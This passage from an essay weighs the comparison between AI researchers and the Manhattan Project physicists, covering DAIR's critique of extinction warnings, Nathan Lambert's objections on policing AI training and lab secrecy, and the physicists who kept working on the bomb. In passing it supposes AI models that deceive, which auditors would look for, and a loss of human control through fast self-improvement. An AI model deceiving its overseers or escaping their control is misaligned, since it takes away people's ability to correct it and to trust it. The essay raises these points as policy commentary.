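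Baker's main point in 2023 was that talk of extinction distracts the public and regulators from such things. DAIR had already published a response to the letter asking for a six-month pause, and it recirculated the response when the extinction sentence appeared. The institute argued that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". It wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative work.

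DAIR meant this as a criticism of people who worry about extinction, but it describes the dissent of 1945 rather well. Franck and Szilard objected to what a particular government was about to do with the bomb, and did not fear that it would escape. A Google employee who writes to the company's chief executive about military contracts follows their example more closely than a signer of the sentence on extinction, which names no person or company.

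Dan Hendrycks, who organized that sentence, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to consider only those. Few people would disagree, but Baker's complaint was about attention, and legislators have a limited amount of it. Some measures serve both purposes. An outside auditor who can inspect a model for signs of deception can also look for bias in how it judges loan applications. In the essay, the legislator asks Congress for a children's privacy law, a law on algorithmic justice and a ban on AI launching nuclear weapons, so at least one politician did not feel forced to choose. That doesn't show that Congress was as interested in biased algorithms after the extinction sentence as it was before.

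The comparison can also cover present harms. Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI, where he led the music generation team, because the company trained models on copyrighted work without paying for it. Suchir Balaji left OpenAI over similar concerns. Cooper likens Newton-Rex to Joseph Rotblat, although music generators are not expected to cause a catastrophe. On that reading, Rotblat's decision to leave work he could no longer justify matters more than the size of the danger.

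### A technology that spreads through use

A bomb's explosion is a distinct event, and in 1945 a handful of officials decided when it would happen. AI does much of its good and harm in ordinary use, through choices that look minor to the people making them, as when a manager stops hiring junior programmers or a student lets a chatbot write an essay. The New Republic's list of likely effects also includes medical breakthroughs, cleverer scams and wars that governments have automated. These effects would matter a great deal, but no single event like the Trinity test would mark their arrival.

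The physicists' remedies are less suited to AI. Franck's committee could suggest rationing uranium because every bomb needed it, though it admitted that rationing would also rule out nuclear power. Limiting the supply of AI would mean giving up many more benefits, and millions of people already use it.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, raised a related objection in Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, written after Nolan's film came out. He argued that physicists who heard that the atom had been split knew at once what they could aim for, whereas in AI both the goal and the danger are unclear. His biggest complaint about the AI safety movement was that it had not said which measurements would count as alarming. Labs have since partly answered this by publishing lists of abilities they would treat as dangerous, but they still choose their own thresholds.

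He also thought AI would be harder to police. Nuclear material gives off radiation, but training an AI model looks much like other heavy computing, and a lab would find it very hard to prove that it was not doing something. This is a good argument against copying nuclear inspections. But training the most capable models takes a great many specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so an inspector could find the buildings. It would be harder to learn what the machines were doing, since the same ones also serve customers.

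Lambert also noticed that many people on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers are "driving for success even though we may hurt ourselves". The physicists feared a German bomb, whereas people who worry about loss of control fear their own product. Lab leaders combine the two fears when they say that a careless rival will build the technology anyway, which lets them treat a danger from their own work as a reason to hurry.

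The comparison fits the training and release of a new model better than what follows. A few people make those decisions, the stakes may be very large, and nobody can take back a model that outsiders have downloaded. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, as in several scenarios, there may even be a threshold comparable to 1945. The comparison fits badly once the model is widely used and its effects depend on habits, prices and local rules. Writers who expect people to lose influence gradually therefore have good reason to choose a different historical comparison.

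Supporters of the comparison acknowledge this difference more readily than any other. Hinton says that the bomb was good for only one thing, Boaz Barak points out that a more capable AI may also be a safer one, and Altman now prefers to compare AI to fire.

### Secrecy and research norms

Lambert's remaining objection is to the comparison's effect on AI researchers. He thinks pressure on the leading labs to see themselves as a new Manhattan Project adds to the strain on a field that used to work in the open. His recommendation was to repair the field's habits and "not build a super project".

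Those habits were already weakening. AI researchers posted papers online as soon as they finished them, and so many people had joined the field that peer review could no longer keep up. Social media accounts with large followings decided which papers people noticed, which rewarded authors for exaggerating. Meanwhile, the companies published less. Lambert compared losing Google DeepMind's papers from a conference to losing MIT and Stanford. Researchers usually confirm an idea by trying it again in new work, so when fewer labs publish, others learn less about which results hold up, and one unclear sentence in a company's report can misdirect spending.

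The comparison could make this worse, because someone who believes that a lab is building the equivalent of a bomb will find secrecy natural and open publication irresponsible. Aschenbrenner argued this way when he used Fermi's unpublished graphite result to support tighter security.

Commercial interests alone could have led AI labs to stop publishing. Lambert calls it normal for companies to stop sharing once a technology works, and he gives no example of a lab that stopped publishing because its staff were thinking about Los Alamos. The comparison may have given some researchers a nobler reason for a policy that their employers wanted anyway.

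Secrecy did not work very well either. Lambert heard an estimate that most of the engineering ideas he had in mind took zero to 18 months to get out of the closed labs. Toby Ord estimated two months to two years for key atomic ideas. The ranges are similar even though the Army had censors and guards, while AI companies mostly rely on contracts.

Szilard asked physicists not to publish when he feared a German bomb, but the scientists' movement later campaigned against secrecy rules, partly because it thought the rules would damage science. People who cite the atomic scientists to defend secrecy leave out that later campaign. Lambert has a similar worry about research norms, so the comparison could support his side just as well.

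### The physicists who stayed

The comparison's most awkward omission is what most of the physicists did. Szilard, Franck and Rotblat stand out because they were exceptions. Nearly everyone else on the Manhattan Project kept working after Germany's defeat removed the original reason for it, and many supported using the bomb.

Even in Chicago, where dissent was strongest, few scientists opposed all military use. Daniels (1945) describes that July's vote in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*. He gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them to some members of their groups. Of 150 voters, 19 chose an option that ruled out military use. The chiefs may not have picked a representative group, but Daniels estimated that about two-thirds of the eligible academic staff voted. In the final version of his petition, which never reached Truman, Szilard conceded that atomic attacks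 "may very well be an effective method of warfare".

Rotblat, whom Cooper quotes, said the others stayed because the work "becomes an addiction". People continue for the sake of producing a gadget, he said, and find a justification afterwards. Lambert points out that many of the physicists remembered the project as the best time of their lives. He attributes this to a clear purpose and recommends that AI researchers look for the same clarity, whereas Rotblat saw that absorption in the work as the danger.

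Scientists could refuse to work on the bomb. Lise Meitner, who had fled the Nazis, declined an invitation to join the project and said, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Cooper compares her to Meredith Whittaker, who spoke for Google employees in 2018 when they objected to a military contract for analyzing drone footage. Google eventually dropped the work, but the bomb project went ahead without Meitner.

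The scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project have a fair defense. Their country was still at war with Japan, and many expected an invasion to kill more people than the bomb would. Some also did more good afterwards than they would have by resigning, because the campaign for civilian control of atomic energy depended on scientists whom senators recognized as builders of the weapon. An AI researcher can use the same defense, but its strength depends on the campaign that follows, and the physicists' campaign came too late to prevent the bombing of Hiroshima.

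Whether people overlook this record depends on why they mention the physicists. Popular Science reported that in 2023 Hendrycks compared the moment with the time atomic scientists warned the world, then quoted Oppenheimer: "We knew the world would not be the same." Oppenheimer was recalling the Trinity test. He had signed the recommendation to use the bomb on Japan a month before that test, so he is a poor example of a scientist who warned in time.

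People who bring up the physicists as a warning to themselves tend to be more accurate. Michael Nielsen compared the two groups because he was troubled by colleagues who feared AI and built it anyway. Cooper, advised to study Oppenheimer for guidance, read three biographies and was sure afterward only of not wanting to end up with a burden like Oppenheimer's.
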